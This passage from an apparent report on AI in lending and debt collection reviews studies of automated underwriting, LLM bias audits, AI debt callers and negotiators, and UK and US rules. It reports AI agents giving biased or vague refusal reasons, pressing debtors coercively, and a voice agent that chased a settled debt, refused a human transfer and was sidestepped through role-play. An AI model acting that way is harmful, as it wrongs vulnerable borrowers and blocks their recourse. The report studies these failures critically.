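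The direction of this result is more credible than its size. Only 2.7% of loans in the sample defaulted within three years, and the estimates apply only to the fewer than a tenth of borrowers whom the threshold moved from one route to the other. But a second comparison, between lenders that automated everything and those that used both methods, found an effect in the same direction. The harm there fell mainly on borrowers with low incomes, low scores or large loans relative to the car's value. During the pandemic, lenders with underwriters sent only slightly more cases to their underwriters, who were already busy, and new ones were hard to hire.

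The two studies are compatible. Software does well while new borrowers resemble those in its data, but a lender cannot know in advance when the resemblance will end. The lender therefore needs someone who watches early arrears and can tighten the cut-off for automatic approval within days, and enough underwriters to handle the extra referrals.

Automation may also reduce discrimination by staff. During the pandemic, the US government's Paycheck Protection Program guaranteed loans to small businesses, so private lenders bore almost no risk but still chose whom to serve. *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) found that Black-owned firms got these loans mainly from automated online lenders, especially in areas with high racial animus. When traditional banks automated their processing, they lent more to Black-owned firms. According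 to NBER's *Racial Disparities in Paycheck Protection Program Lending* (2021), those firms were least likely to get loans from small and mid-sized banks, where staff judgement could influence decisions most.

Howell and colleagues attribute their result to automation, which made small loans worthwhile for banks, extended their geographic reach and removed human bias. But the government carried the risk, so the software processed paperwork and did not have to predict who would repay. The study supports taking discretion away from biased staff, but it does not show whether credit scores are fair.

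Evidence from ordinary mortgages is more mixed. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* associates automated underwriting with smaller racial gaps in who gets a loan but slightly larger gaps in what borrowers pay. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* found that differences in observable risk explained most of the gap in refusals. Some of the remaining one or two percentage points reflected risks the researchers could not see directly. Minority applicants were also less likely to pass automated systems that ignored race, because they had lower credit scores and larger debts on average. Replacing a prejudiced underwriter with a scorecard can therefore remove the prejudice, but unequal finances will still lead to unequal approval rates.

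### Language models as underwriters

Lenders don't normally use language models to score credit risk. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, note that these models usually predict less well than established ones when working from structured data such as balances and payment records. Language models are better suited to reading text, so a lender might have one interpret an applicant's documents and pass the result to a conventional scorecard. Any bias in that interpretation would then affect the score.

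The first audits found a great deal of bias. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo six versions of each of 1,000 real American mortgage applications. The versions differed only in credit score and in whether they described the applicant as Black or white. The model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants and suggested interest rates 0.35 points higher. With low credit scores, the approval gap grew to 13.3 points. It fell to 1.3 points when only the applicant's name suggested race. Adding an instruction to "use no bias" eliminated the approval gap and cut the interest gap to 0.14 points. All eight models they tested, which were current in April 2024, suggested higher rates for Black applicants.

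Some newer models pass a test of this kind. Tripathy and Buckmann, Bank of England staff writing in their own names, created 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that were identical except for names associated with Black or white Americans. Google's Gemma 3 showed no gap in approvals, and the main findings held for versions of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The models' internal calculations still separated the two groups, more so in later stages of processing, but this did not affect their ordinary decisions.

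In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) varied the neighbourhood instead of the name. They built 8,373 pairs from real applications that lenders had refused. Each pair described the same applicant in two areas of similar relative income, one with a large minority population and one mostly white. Three of four small open models refused the minority-area version significantly more often. The largest gap was for Llama-3.1-8B, which refused 54.7% of applications placed in mainly Hispanic areas of New York and 34.0% of the same applications placed in white areas.

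Tripathy and Buckmann had used the same Llama model. A lender that tested it only with names could have declared it fair and then used it on applications that include addresses. Agarwal and colleagues made the problem easier to produce, however, because they gave the models each area's minority percentage and had no credit scores to give them. A lender can leave the percentage out, but an address may convey much of the same information.

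Their study also found discrimination in the reasons for refusal. Mistral-7B refused the two versions at nearly the same rate. When it refused both versions of an application from a Hispanic area of New York, it gave "Other" as a reason for 51.3% of the Hispanic-area versions and 7.7% of the white-area versions. A refused applicant can't check or correct "Other", and American law requires lenders to give specific reasons. A finance-specialised version of Llama cited credit history more often for some minority areas, even though the researchers had supplied no credit history. A lender should therefore take its reasons from the factors that determined the decision, and should not ask a language model to write them afterwards.

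Instructions reduced bias less reliably than in Bowen and colleagues' test. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore neighbourhood demographics cut its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. Bias also does not always run in the expected direction. Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (2026) found that most models chose women slightly more often than men for favourable decisions such as loan approvals. None of these audits covers the strongest models of late 2026, so a lender that wants to use one needs its own tests that include names, addresses and reasons.

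### Can refused applicants spot a mistake?

A right to contest a refusal helps only those who can tell that something went wrong. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a research note for the FCA, reports an experiment that tested whether 8,860 UK adults could spot such errors. Each participant judged five invented credit decisions, of which two were correct and three were wrongful refusals. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four types of explanation and paid them for right answers.

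In one wrongful refusal, the algorithm used incorrect data showing a debt collection account that the applicant did not have. In another, it relied entirely on debt collection accounts and disregarded an income of £180,000. In the last, it failed to consider relevant facts, including an income of £280,000. The table gives the approximate share of participants who challenged each refusal.

| Explanation | Incorrect data | Reliance on one factor | Relevant facts ignored |
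|---|---|---|---|
| All the data available to the algorithm | 92% | 77% | 51% |
| The factors it used and their importance | 94% | 71% | 40% |
| A combination of the two | 95% | 71% | 36% |
| The combination plus the exact decision rule | 93% | 59% | 31% |

Nearly everyone noticed the incorrect data, whichever explanation they saw. Faulty logic was harder to spot, especially for participants who were told more about how the algorithm worked. The researchers suggest that people who saw the rule checked whether the algorithm had followed it but forgot to ask whether the rule was sensible. The participants who did worse were also more confident that they could challenge a wrong decision (between 76% and 78%, compared with 72% of those who saw only the data).

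This raises a concern about the kind of explanation that the EU's highest court suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which tells a customer how different data would have changed the result. Such an explanation could make a bad rule seem unavoidable. Belton and colleagues did not test that exact form, but a decision rule gives similar information.

The participants were judging strangers' applications and knew that the algorithm could make mistakes. A real applicant knows her own finances better, but may be upset, busy or convinced that the computer must be right. Even so, the results suggest that customers should check the data and the lender should check the logic. A lender that relies on appeals will hear about wrong entries but miss many bad rules. Beyond the Consumer Duty's general rules, the FCA does not specifically require lenders to explain how AI reached a credit decision.

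### Approvals that nobody appeals

A right to human intervention on request offers little to someone who gets a loan she cannot afford, because she has no reason to request it when it could help. She is usually pleased to get the loan, and the trouble begins months later. She may then blame herself, or not connect the missed rent with the lending decision. A refused applicant, by contrast, knows about the decision at once and has a reason to object.

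The lender learns about a bad approval if the borrower defaults, but not if she makes every payment by going without essentials, because a loan repaid that way looks like a success in the default rate. To find such cases, a lender that approves loans automatically has to watch for other signs, such as new borrowing elsewhere soon after the loan or repeated requests to move a payment date.

The case for human review is also stronger for larger loans. On a £500 card limit, a £15 review costs 3% of the amount, and the lender can lower the limit later if it was a mistake. On a £180,000 mortgage, the same review costs less than 0.01%, and a mistake can be serious: someone can lose their home if the loan is wrongly approved, or be unable to buy one if it is wrongly refused. Buying a home takes weeks, so a half-hour review by an underwriter adds little delay.

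An increase in a credit limit shows why the amount alone is a poor guide to whether a system may decide without a person. Suppose a customer owes £1,900 on a card with a £2,000 limit and has been making only the minimum payments. The lender's software raises her limit by £800. Her use of the available credit falls from 95% to 68%, which a scoring model may treat as an improvement although she has repaid nothing. If she borrows the extra £800 at 30% a year, the interest comes to about £20 a month. She had £15 a month left after essentials, so she is now about £5 a month short before repaying any of the £800.

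A tier based on amounts would put this decision far below the care worker's £6,000 loan. The lender may also make this decision without the customer asking for anything. The warning signs are already in the lender's own payment records, so its software should not offer increases to customers who are making only minimum payments or have recently missed a bill. This rule will exclude some people who could have managed the extra credit, but they lose only an unsolicited offer and can still ask for an increase, which an underwriter can consider.

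### Thin files and disputed data

Young people and recent immigrants often have a thin file, meaning little or no borrowing history, which makes their credit scores less precise. Economists call this imprecision noise, and *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) examines its connection with disparities in consumer credit.

Two invented applicants show how noise in a risk estimate affects the case for referral. Both have an estimated default risk of 12%, and the lender refuses anyone above 10%. The first has 15 years of credit history, and nearly everyone with a file like hers has a true risk between 11% and 13%. The second has only a phone contract. Of every ten people with files like hers, seven have a true risk of 6% and three have a risk of 26%, so the average is also 12%. Further enquiry would rarely change the decision for the first applicant. For the second, a year of bank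 statements and rent payments might show which group she belongs to. If the lender refuses people like her on the score alone, most of those it refuses have a true risk below its 10% limit.

A lender can therefore be justified in treating applicants with equal scores differently, and it should set its referral threshold by the uncertainty of the estimate as well as its level. The underwriter needs information that isn't already in the applicant's thin file, though. If the applicant can share her bank data electronically, software might also do the second assessment, with an underwriter needed only for what the data do not explain, such as a gap between jobs.

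The need for a person is clearer when an applicant disputes the data. If she says a debt on her file belongs to someone else, running the same model on the same file will produce the same refusal. A person has to check her evidence, contact the credit agency if necessary and correct the record before the system calculates a new score. The same applies to a mistaken fraud alert, which can block an honest applicant before the lender has considered her finances.

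### Matching decisions to autonomy levels

The table applies the five autonomy levels to these decisions. Level 4 covers both prior approval and review by exception, so the oversight column shows which one applies. In the EU, automatic refusals also need an exception under Article 22.

| Decision | Level | Oversight | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a small loan | 5, observer | Outcome monitoring that covers hardship as well as default | Automatic approval: common practice. Monitoring outcomes: regulator's expectation (UK) |
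| Refuse a small loan far beyond the cut-off | 5, observer | Outcome monitoring, a random sample for underwriters, and a person on request | Person on request: law (EU). Specific reasons: law (US). Sampling: inference |
| Decide a small loan near the cut-off | 4, approver | Review by exception, with an underwriter deciding referred cases | Common practice |
| Raise a credit limit with no sign of difficulty | 5, observer | Outcome monitoring of balances and minimum payments | Inference |
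| Raise a credit limit despite signs of difficulty | 4, approver | No automatic offers, and prior approval if the customer asks | Avoiding foreseeable harm: regulator's expectation (UK). Prior approval: inference |
| Approve a mortgage | 4, approver | Prior approval by an underwriter | Inference |
| Refuse a mortgage | 3, consultant | The system recommends and an underwriter decides | Manual review after "Caution" or "Refer": common practice (US). Elsewhere: inference |
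| Decide a thin-file application | 2, collaborator | An underwriter obtains new information and the system recalculates | Inference |
| Decide a case with disputed data | 2, collaborator | A person examines the evidence and corrects the record before a new decision | Right to contest an automated refusal and obtain human intervention: law (EU). Correction before any new score: inference |

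## Collections: how far a system may pursue a debt

Most people who apply for credit can pay their bills, but a collections department deals with people who have already missed a payment, and most of them are in some kind of difficulty. As a debt moves through the collections process, a mistake harms the borrower more, and the borrower usually has fewer resources to recover from it. A lender therefore can't treat vulnerable customers as the exception in collections.

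### From a reminder to repossession

A debt may pass through seven stages, although many borrowers pay and leave the process at an early one.

1. **Reminder.** The lender sends a message about the missed payment. It can usually put a mistake right, unless the wrong person has read the message.
2. **Contact.** An adviser or a voice agent asks why the borrower has not paid. The lender can correct a wrong note of the conversation if somebody notices it.
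3. **Repayment plan.** The borrower agrees to clear the arrears in instalments. The lender can reduce them later, but that will not pay the rent she missed to keep up.
4. **Wider forbearance.** The lender freezes interest, accepts token payments or pauses them. It can grant next month what it refuses today, but the borrower has to get through the month.
5. **Default.** The lender treats the agreement as broken and tells credit agencies. It can delete a mistaken entry, but another lender may already have refused her because of it.
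6. **Sale of the debt.** Another company buys the right to collect. The lender may be able to buy the debt back, but by then the buyer may have pursued her without knowing her history.
7. **Court action or repossession.** The lender can sometimes withdraw a claim. Once it has sold her home or car, it can usually offer only money.

Early mistakes also affect later stages. An adviser who approved court action against the care worker for supposedly breaking a promise would be reviewing the last decision but relying on the first, which was how to sort her text message.

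### A Chinese lender's experiments with AI callers

The best evidence on AI debt callers comes from a large online lender in China. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied more than 22 million overdue debts that entered collection between April 2021 and November 2022. The company makes unsecured loans, mostly at 24% annual interest, and 70% of its customers are under 30. Its AI callers used a clearly synthetic voice, stated the amount overdue, answered simple questions and asked for a promise to pay.

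The company randomly selected 10% of its larger debts from borrowers who were late for the second time and split them at random into two groups. People called one group throughout. AI called the other group on days 2 to 5 after the due date, and people took over on day 6.

The researchers also compared debts on either side of a threshold of 300 yuan (about $42) in outstanding principal. The company left almost all debts at or below the threshold to AI permanently, while people took over slightly larger ones by day 6. Borrowers just above and just below the threshold are much alike, so the comparison works like an experiment. It understates the gap between AI and human collectors in the first few days, because AI also made most of the early calls about the slightly larger debts.

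The table shows how much less money was collected than from the group that people called or took over, in percentage points of the amount initially overdue. The researchers discounted later payments, so earlier ones count for more.

| Days after the due date | AI for four days, then people | AI permanently, small debts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 4 |
| 5 | 12 | – |
| 10 | 2 | – |
| 30 | 0.8 | 9 |
| 360 | 0.7 | about 5 |

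Human collectors who took over from AI made up most of the shortfall within days, but never quite all of it. Borrowers whom AI had called first were also one to two percentage points more likely to miss each of their next 12 monthly payments.

To test whether any weak start would have this effect, the researchers looked at borrowers whose first call came at a weekend or from an inexperienced employee. Those borrowers also paid less at first, but they caught up within days or had nearly caught up by the end of the year. This suggests that the AI calls themselves did lasting damage. The researchers are cautious about this conclusion because even the weaker human callers were far more effective than the AI, so a person as ineffective as the AI might have done the same harm.

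When AI kept the small debts permanently, its long-run shortfall was largest among borrowers with low credit scores and fell towards two points among those with high scores. Choi and colleagues suggest that high scorers mainly needed a reminder, which a machine can give. This supports automating reminders more than automating the conversations that follow.

Upgrading the AI changed little overall. The largest improvement raised collections by three points over the first five days, but it left harder cases for the human callers, who then collected less. Net of wages, AI still did worse than people except on small debts, where the two were about equal. This comparison excludes the cost of recruiting and managing more than 2,000 callers and of developing the software.

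### Why borrowers paid people more

On the first call they answered, borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise payment to AI than to a person, and 18 points less likely to pay that day. A promise to AI was also a weaker sign that the borrower would pay. Borrowers who promised a person to pay were 25 points more likely to do so by the end of the day than those who made no promise. With AI, the difference was 13 points. Choi and colleagues think people may feel no moral duty to a machine, or find it less unpleasant to break their word to one.

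The figures on promises need careful interpretation because borrowers chose whether to make one, and because the human callers accepted promises to pay by the end of the next day, while the AI counted only promises to pay the same day. The gap in same-day payments does not depend on how a promise is defined.

Other explanations account for less of the gap. Borrowers were no more likely to hang up on AI than on people in the first ten seconds, although their conversations with people lasted 31 seconds longer on average. Human callers also left less time between calls, which explained roughly 1.7 points of the 8.8-point gap on the first day.

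Some of the human advantage probably came from embarrassing borrowers in front of people they knew. Customers had to name two "emergency contacts", usually parents or colleagues, who had no legal duty to repay the loan. Before April 2022, human callers were much more likely than the AI to ring these contacts by day 4. The company then barred all calls to contacts until day 5, and the AI's shortfall by day 4 fell from 13.3 points to 9.4.

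The AI in these experiments was a scripted system that sorted replies into seven categories. Current language models converse far more freely, so the gap may now be smaller. But better conversation may not close the gap if borrowers hold back because they know they are talking to a machine.

### What repayment leaves out

The experiments measured how much borrowers paid, but not where they found the money. The AI usually asked for payment within two hours and would extend the deadline only to the end of the day. It might suggest that someone short of cash borrow from family or friends. The experiments would count a borrower who took that advice as just as much of a success as one who paid from savings. Late fees also counted as money collected, so charging a struggling borrower more could improve the result.

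The AI's weaker performance was therefore not necessarily bad for borrowers. Some of those it failed to persuade may have kept enough money for food, while others will have run up late fees and damaged their credit records. Repayment data cannot show how many were in each group.

A short measurement period can make an unaffordable promise look better than an affordable one. Suppose a borrower has £90 a month left after essentials. One caller gets her to agree to £150 a month, and she manages only three payments. Another caller would have settled for £90, which she could have kept paying. After three months, the first caller would have collected £450 and the second £270. After a year, the totals would be £450 and £1,080, but a manager who sets bonuses or trains a model on quarterly results would already have rewarded the first caller.

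The Chinese lender checked its employees' claims that borrowers had promised to pay, and deducted 300 yuan from an employee's salary for each false claim. The average salary was about 5,000 yuan a month. The deductions stopped employees from inventing promises, but gave them no reason to ask whether borrowers could afford to pay what they promised.

### Language models as negotiators

*AI Usage in the Banking and Financial Services Industry* (Hail and Huffman, 2025) reports that lenders now use AI to predict whether borrowers will repay, recommend how to contact them and negotiate repayment. *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models negotiate, using 390 of 975 synthetic debts created from a financial technology company's records. Each model bargained with a simulated debtor over a discount, an immediate payment,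 its date and the number of instalments. Two finance professionals did the same task for comparison.

The models made larger concessions than the professionals and usually recovered the money more slowly. GPT-4o recovered it almost as quickly as the professionals, but its debtors would have spent about 6.2 days in the worst financial condition, compared with 3.8 under the professionals' terms. A generous discount does not help much if the first instalment falls due before payday. The comparison included only two professionals, though, and the researchers estimated most of the debtors' finances.

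Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone is unique*, made the simulated debtors more lifelike by basing their personalities on 1,000 real collection calls. They tested 16 models, most of which reached agreement in fewer than three-quarters of cases. The results varied with the type of debtor:

| Type of debtor | Agreement reached | Long-term sustainability score | Satisfaction score |
|---|---|---|---|
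| Cooperative | 86.1% | 99.6% | 7.8 |
| Helpless | 80.4% | 90.7% | 7.5 |
| Avoidant | 65.1% | 95.6% | 7.0 |
| Confrontational | 52.8% | 97.4% | 6.1 |

The helpless debtors agreed readily and got the least sustainable repayment plans. Another language model read the conversations and gave them the second-highest satisfaction score. A lender that judged its agent by agreements and satisfaction would count these debtors as successes. Confrontational debtors reached fewer but more sustainable agreements.

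Yang and colleagues found that the models they tested were often rigid or "subtly coercive", for example when they stressed legal consequences without acknowledging distress. Those models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 4.0, are well behind the best of late 2026. A more capable negotiator might find plans that suit both sides, or might only be better at getting debtors to accept its terms.

The goal that developers set largely determines which of these happens. *EmoDistill* (2026) describes an agent that negotiates business debts. Its developers instruct it to minimise the days until payment and score its replies by how close they keep to the creditor's target. The agent in *EQ-Negotiator* (2025) changes its strategy according to the emotional context. An agent that both pursued fast payment and adapted to emotions could learn to exploit frightened borrowers.

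A system can also express sympathy without changing what it demands. *A Diverse and Effective Retrieval-Based Debt Collection System with Expert Knowledge* (2025) describes software that writes scripts based on a major bank's collection calls. If a debtor mentions unemployment, the reply should "first empathize and then proceed with the standard collection strategy".

### Voice agents and debts that people do not owe

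Companies that sell voice agents propose splitting the work between the agent and staff. In *Automated Debt Collection & Payment Reminders*, the vendor Voice.ai offers an agent that handles routine reminders, records promises to pay, and transfers disputes, hardship cases and complaints to staff. This works only if the agent recognises disputes.

Wired's *AI Is Taking Over the Most Cursed Job in the World* (2026) describes a call that an American named Ben received from Eve, an AI agent working for the collection company ProCollect. The call was to collect $266 he had owed a former landlord, but he had settled the debt five months earlier. Futurism reports that the agent refused to connect him to a person, and that he reached an employee only after drawing the agent into a sexual role-play. The employee confirmed that he owed nothing.

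When someone says "I have already paid", the case should leave automated collection at once, because the record the agent is using may be wrong, as it was in this call. One call can't establish how often this happens. The Australian government made a related mistake on a national scale in its Robodebt scheme. It averaged people's annual income to estimate whether it had overpaid their benefits, which gave wrong results for those with irregular work, and then left them to disprove the debts. Many of the debts did not exist, so more polite calls would not have solved the problem.

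A lender can make an agent safer by restricting what it may say. *Following the Flow the Law Requires* (Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn, 2026) describes a Thai voice agent that speaks only sentences the creditor has approved, so it cannot invent a threat. The creditor's procedure can also stop it from looking up a balance before the person on the line has confirmed their name. After training, the agent passed 40 of 43 test scenarios, up from 15.

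In a typical procedure, software could check 8 of the 35 rules, and the agent received the rest as ordinary text. The tests used transcripts with simulated callers, so they left out bad lines and real distress. When the researchers audited their own procedures, they found that in about 1% of the generated training conversations, the agent disclosed a balance without verifying the person's identity. Three procedures recorded a caller's silence as a successful outcome, and the automatic tests missed the error. Limiting an agent to approved sentences stops it from saying the wrong thing, but the list may not include a suitable response to a borrower who has stopped talking.

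### What UK rules require

British lenders have to follow chapter 7 of the FCA's consumer credit sourcebook, which mixes binding rules with guidance. The FCA's *CONC 7.3 Treatment of customers in or approaching arrears or in default* requires lenders to show these customers forbearance and due consideration. Lenders must take into account the individual circumstances they know about, or should know about. The care worker's lender would struggle to use its own software's misfiling of her message as an excuse for not knowing she was ill.

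Several binding rules limit how hard a lender may press. It must not:

- pressure a customer to pay within an unreasonably short time, or to raise the money by borrowing or selling property;
- threaten court action to make someone pay more than they can reasonably afford;
- repossess a home, goods or a vehicle except as a last resort;
- start or continue repossession while the customer is keeping to a forbearance arrangement.

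The lender must also take all reasonable steps to ensure that repayment arrangements are sustainable. Under the guidance, a plan is unlikely to be sustainable if the customer cannot also pay for priorities such as rent, council tax and food. If a customer or debt adviser is developing a repayment plan, the lender must stop pursuing the debt for a reasonable period, generally 30 days. The Chinese lender's script, with its two-hour deadline and suggestion to borrow from relatives, would probably break these rules whether a machine or a person read it out.

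Software can enforce some of the rules better than staff can. It can apply every 30-day pause and block repossession for as long as the agreed payments arrive. The FCA's *CONC 7 Arrears, default and recovery (including repossessions)* also stops a firm from trying to take a payment for a high-cost short-term loan from a customer's account after two refused attempts, which software can easily count. Judging whether a repayment plan is sustainable is harder. If a mother of two enters £40 a month for food, the budget may balance, but someone needs to ask her about that figure.

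The rules in section 7.3 do not require a person to make any of the decisions but, like the Consumer Duty, they hold the lender responsible for what its system misses. A lender could therefore let software grant a one-month pause with little legal risk, but would find an automatic refusal much harder to defend.

Chapter 7 also requires lenders to have clear and effective policies for customers they understand or reasonably suspect to be vulnerable. The guidance mentions people with mental health difficulties or limited mental capacity. The FCA (2024) set out a matching rule for mortgage lenders in a separate instrument. Because reasonable suspicion is enough, a lender can't wait for a diagnosis before it acts. If its software has flagged a borrower as possibly confused, the lender may struggle to claim later that it suspected nothing.

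A borrower's limited mental capacity is a particular problem for an agent that looks for agreement, because someone who does not understand a repayment plan may still accept it quickly and say a clear "yes" on the recording. The agent could ask the borrower to explain the plan in her own words, and pass her to a trained adviser if she cannot.

A firm also must not ignore a customer's claim that a debt is settled or disputed, or keep demanding payment without showing why the claim is wrong. In Britain, Ben's first answer should therefore have stopped Eve's demands. Under the guidance, lenders reviewing their policies should consider all the support a customer received, not only individual interactions. Such a review might have caught the care worker's month of reminders.

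The FCA has also recognised that contacting customers can do harm. It dropped a proposal to make lenders notify customers of a payment shortfall not put right within five days, according to TLT's *FCA strengthens protections for customers in financial difficulty*. Many customers catch up within 30 days, and extra messages might have been counterproductive.

### Call limits and artificial voices in the US

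American rules limit contact more directly. Under Regulation F, the federal rules on debt collection, a collector who calls more than seven times within seven consecutive days is presumed to be harassing the debtor, as Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues explain. Collectors must also disclose in their first communication that they are trying to collect a debt. These rules mainly bind companies that collect for others, so they usually don't cover a lender collecting its own loans.

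The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone services, ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" voices under telephone consumer law, so companies generally need a person's consent before using them in calls to a mobile phone. Hail and Huffman add that the US had no comprehensive federal AI law in 2025, and that agencies were applying the same legal standards to AI as to people.

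A numerical limit is easy to program and audit, and it is especially useful for AI callers because each extra call costs almost nothing. In the Chinese trial, human collectors called each borrower about six times on the first day, and the AI called nearly five times. Where the AI kept handling the small debts, it was still calling almost twice a day after a year. An American collector calling at that rate would be presumed to be harassing people, so the trial's repayment gaps may not hold in countries with stricter limits.

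However, a collector can stay within the limit and still misunderstand the borrower on all seven calls in a week. A limit on calls also would not have counted the text messages the care worker received.

A duty to disclose that a caller is an AI, such as the EU's, can also make the calls less effective. Choi and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment in which AI callers sold loan renewals as well as proficient employees did when they didn't disclose that they were machines. Disclosing it at the start of the call cut their success rate by 80%. Lenders therefore have a commercial reason to disclose as late and as inconspicuously as the law allows.

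### Is it easier to tell a machine?

The industry argues that AI suits people who avoid their lender out of shame. PaymentsJournal (2026) presents AI agents as a way to reach borrowers whose stress or embarrassment affects how they respond to a bill. Knibbs reports in Wired that companies using voice bots claim the bots are more polite and less embarrassing for borrowers.

The Chinese experiments offer some indirect support. If people feel less moral pressure when dealing with a machine, they may find it easier both to break promises to it and to admit that they cannot pay. But the researchers did not measure disclosure, and the system they studied would have handled it poorly. When a borrower shouted or complained about the calls, the AI could not classify the reply and moved to its closing words. It did the same after a long silence, which happened in 22% of calls. Some of those silences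 were probably bad lines or voicemail, but the system had no way to find out whether someone was upset.

An employee might hear a borrower crying and still not help. The human callers earned more when they collected more, so they had little reason to ask what was wrong. A lender that wants staff to notice distress has to pay them for dealing with it, or at least not penalise them for a call that ends without a payment.

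The two arguments are easier to reconcile if borrowers can tell a machine they are having trouble paying and then get help from a person. Every reminder could include replies such as "I can't pay" and "I'd like help", which would pause collection and let the borrower choose a call or a written chat with an adviser. The care worker could have pressed a button instead of relying on software to interpret "off sick". The lender should check how often these replies change the way borrowers are treated.

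Software can also choose whom to call and leave the conversation to people. Laudenbach and Siegel's *Personal Communication in an Automated World* found that late borrowers who spoke to a randomly assigned bank agent were much more likely to clear their arrears than those who did not. Choi and colleagues cite a study by Zhou in which human callers collected more when an algorithm chose their borrowers than when collection officers did. *Algorithmic Decisions in Debt Collection* registers a similar trial with 7,839 borrowers, in which one team makes all the calls and only the choice of calls differs. But an algorithm trained on repayment will tend to select borrowers who pay when called. They may not be the ones who most need a conversation, so a lender would need a separate list for those who do.

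### Matching stages to autonomy levels

In collections, a system can safely have more freedom to help borrowers than to refuse them help. If it wrongly grants a month's pause in payments, the lender waits longer for its money, whereas a wrong refusal may leave the borrower unable to pay her rent. Help can still have side effects, such as a larger balance or a mark on her credit file, so the system has to explain them before she accepts.

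In the table, the FCA's binding rules count as law and its guidance as the regulator's expectation. A signal that stops automated contact at one stage should also stop it at every later stage.

| Stage | Level | Oversight | Signals that should stop automated contact | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a reminder | 5, observer | Outcome monitoring, with a cap on messages | "Already paid", wrong person, or any reply that is not a plain payment date | Automatic reminders: common practice. No unjustified demands on a disputed debt: law (UK). Limit on calls: law (US). Message cap and other stops: inference |
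| Discuss the arrears | 4, approver | Review by exception | Illness, bereavement, distress, confusion, long silence, or a request for a person | Considering known circumstances: law (UK). Transfer to an adviser: inference |
| Agree a repayment plan | 4, approver | Review by exception, with automatic agreement only within a checked budget | Too little left for essentials, an implausible budget, or a debt adviser at work on a plan | Sustainable plans and a pause while someone develops one: law (UK). Thirty days: regulator's expectation (UK). Budget check by a person: inference |
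| Grant a short pause or freeze interest | 5, observer | Outcome monitoring | A repeat request, or a sign that the difficulty will last | Forbearance: law (UK). Automatic approval: inference |
| Refuse forbearance | 3, consultant | The system recommends and an adviser decides | Any request for help, until the adviser has answered it | Inference |
| Register a default | 4, approver | Prior approval | An unread message, an open dispute or an undecided request for help | Inference |
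| Sell the debt | 4, approver | Prior approval, after a check that the customer's history will go with the debt | A current plan, an open dispute or a recorded support need | Notice to the customer if servicing changes: law (UK). Prior approval: inference |
| Go to court or repossess | 1, operator | A person investigates and decides, using software only to gather records | Payments arriving under a plan, untried alternatives, or doubt about mental capacity | Repossession only as a last resort, and never during a plan the customer is keeping to: law (UK). Decision by a person: inference |

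## Complaints: when a system may judge a grievance

A borrower's complaint may expose a mistake that nobody at the lender had noticed. Complaints are therefore a check on automated lending and collections, and that check weakens if software also judges the complaints.

Suppose an AI collections agent refuses forbearance to 1,000 borrowers and is wrong in 50 cases. Twenty of those 50 borrowers complain. An investigator who phoned them and read their messages might uphold 18 complaints, while a system that relied on the agent's own records might uphold four. If the system judged the complaints, managers would see four proven mistakes in 1,000 refusals and might give the agent more autonomy.

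One of Mills's examples of the highest autonomy level is an AI system that resolves customers' requests from start to finish while people check the quality of its work and review complaints about it. If the firm later has AI handle those complaints too, those people lose one of their two sources of information about the system.

### Seven tasks in one complaint

Handling a complaint involves seven tasks, and some need a person much more than others.

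1. **Recognising it.** The care worker's email was plainly a complaint. Many customers write something more like "I told you last month that I was ill", which software could mistake for a query.
2. **Sorting it.** The lender decides how urgent the complaint is and who should deal with it.
3. **Gathering the facts.** Someone collects the account records, messages and calls.
4. **Deciding.** The lender judges whether it treated the customer badly.
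5. **Setting redress.** It chooses a remedy, such as money, an apology or a corrected record.
6. **Writing the reply.** It explains the decision and what the customer can do next.
7. **Finding causes.** It looks for the same fault in other cases.

The care worker's lender did the first six and offered her £150 for the unwanted reminders. But if it had understood her text message, it could have lowered her payments before she missed a second one, so its mistake may have added to the arrears on her credit file. The £150 did not correct the file. The lender also never checked how many other borrowers had written "off sick".

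Language models can already do some of the sorting of complaints. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026) cites comparisons in which some models classified complaints well without examples to learn from. But classifying a complaint correctly does not settle who is right. Mills lists upholding a complaint, granting credit and paying an insurance claim as decisions where controls matter most.

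Mills expects people to stay involved in complex complaints, disputed transactions, and cases of possible fraud or financial loss. Read literally, "financial loss" would cover most complaints about money, so firms will probably apply it only to larger losses. They would then have to decide how large a loss must be to require a person's involvement.

### What the FCA's complaints rules require

The complaints rules for British financial firms are in DISP, a part of the FCA's handbook. *DISP 1.4 Complaints resolution rules* requires a firm to investigate each complaint "competently, diligently and impartially" and obtain more information if necessary. The firm must assess fairly, consistently and promptly whether to uphold the complaint and what redress is appropriate. It must then explain its decision clearly, and provide promptly any redress the customer accepts.

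The FCA's *DISP 1.6 Complaints time limit rules* generally give a firm eight weeks to send a final response. For complaints about payment services or electronic money, the limit is 15 business days, or 35 in exceptional circumstances. A firm that rejects a complaint must give reasons. The final response must also tell the customer that she can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, a free and independent body that resolves disputes with financial firms. If the firm has not sent a final response after eight weeks, it must explain the delay, and she can then go to the ombudsman.

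Neither set of rules requires a person to investigate or decide a complaint, so a firm may use software that can do what the rules require. Software can easily meet every deadline, pay redress the same day and put the ombudsman's details in every letter, but the FCA may judge a firm's responses on quality as well as speed.

Competence is harder to establish. Under FCA guidance, the factors relevant to assessing a complaint may include all the available evidence, similar complaints and the ombudsman's decisions on them. Software can search far more past decisions than a handler could read, but the lender has to check that any decision the software cites exists and supports the point.

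To investigate diligently, the system also has to detect missing evidence. If the care worker had mentioned her illness in a call that nobody recorded, her file would have looked complete. A good handler would ask her what she had said and when. A system could do the same only if its designers had built it to treat her recollection as evidence, even when the file didn't support it.

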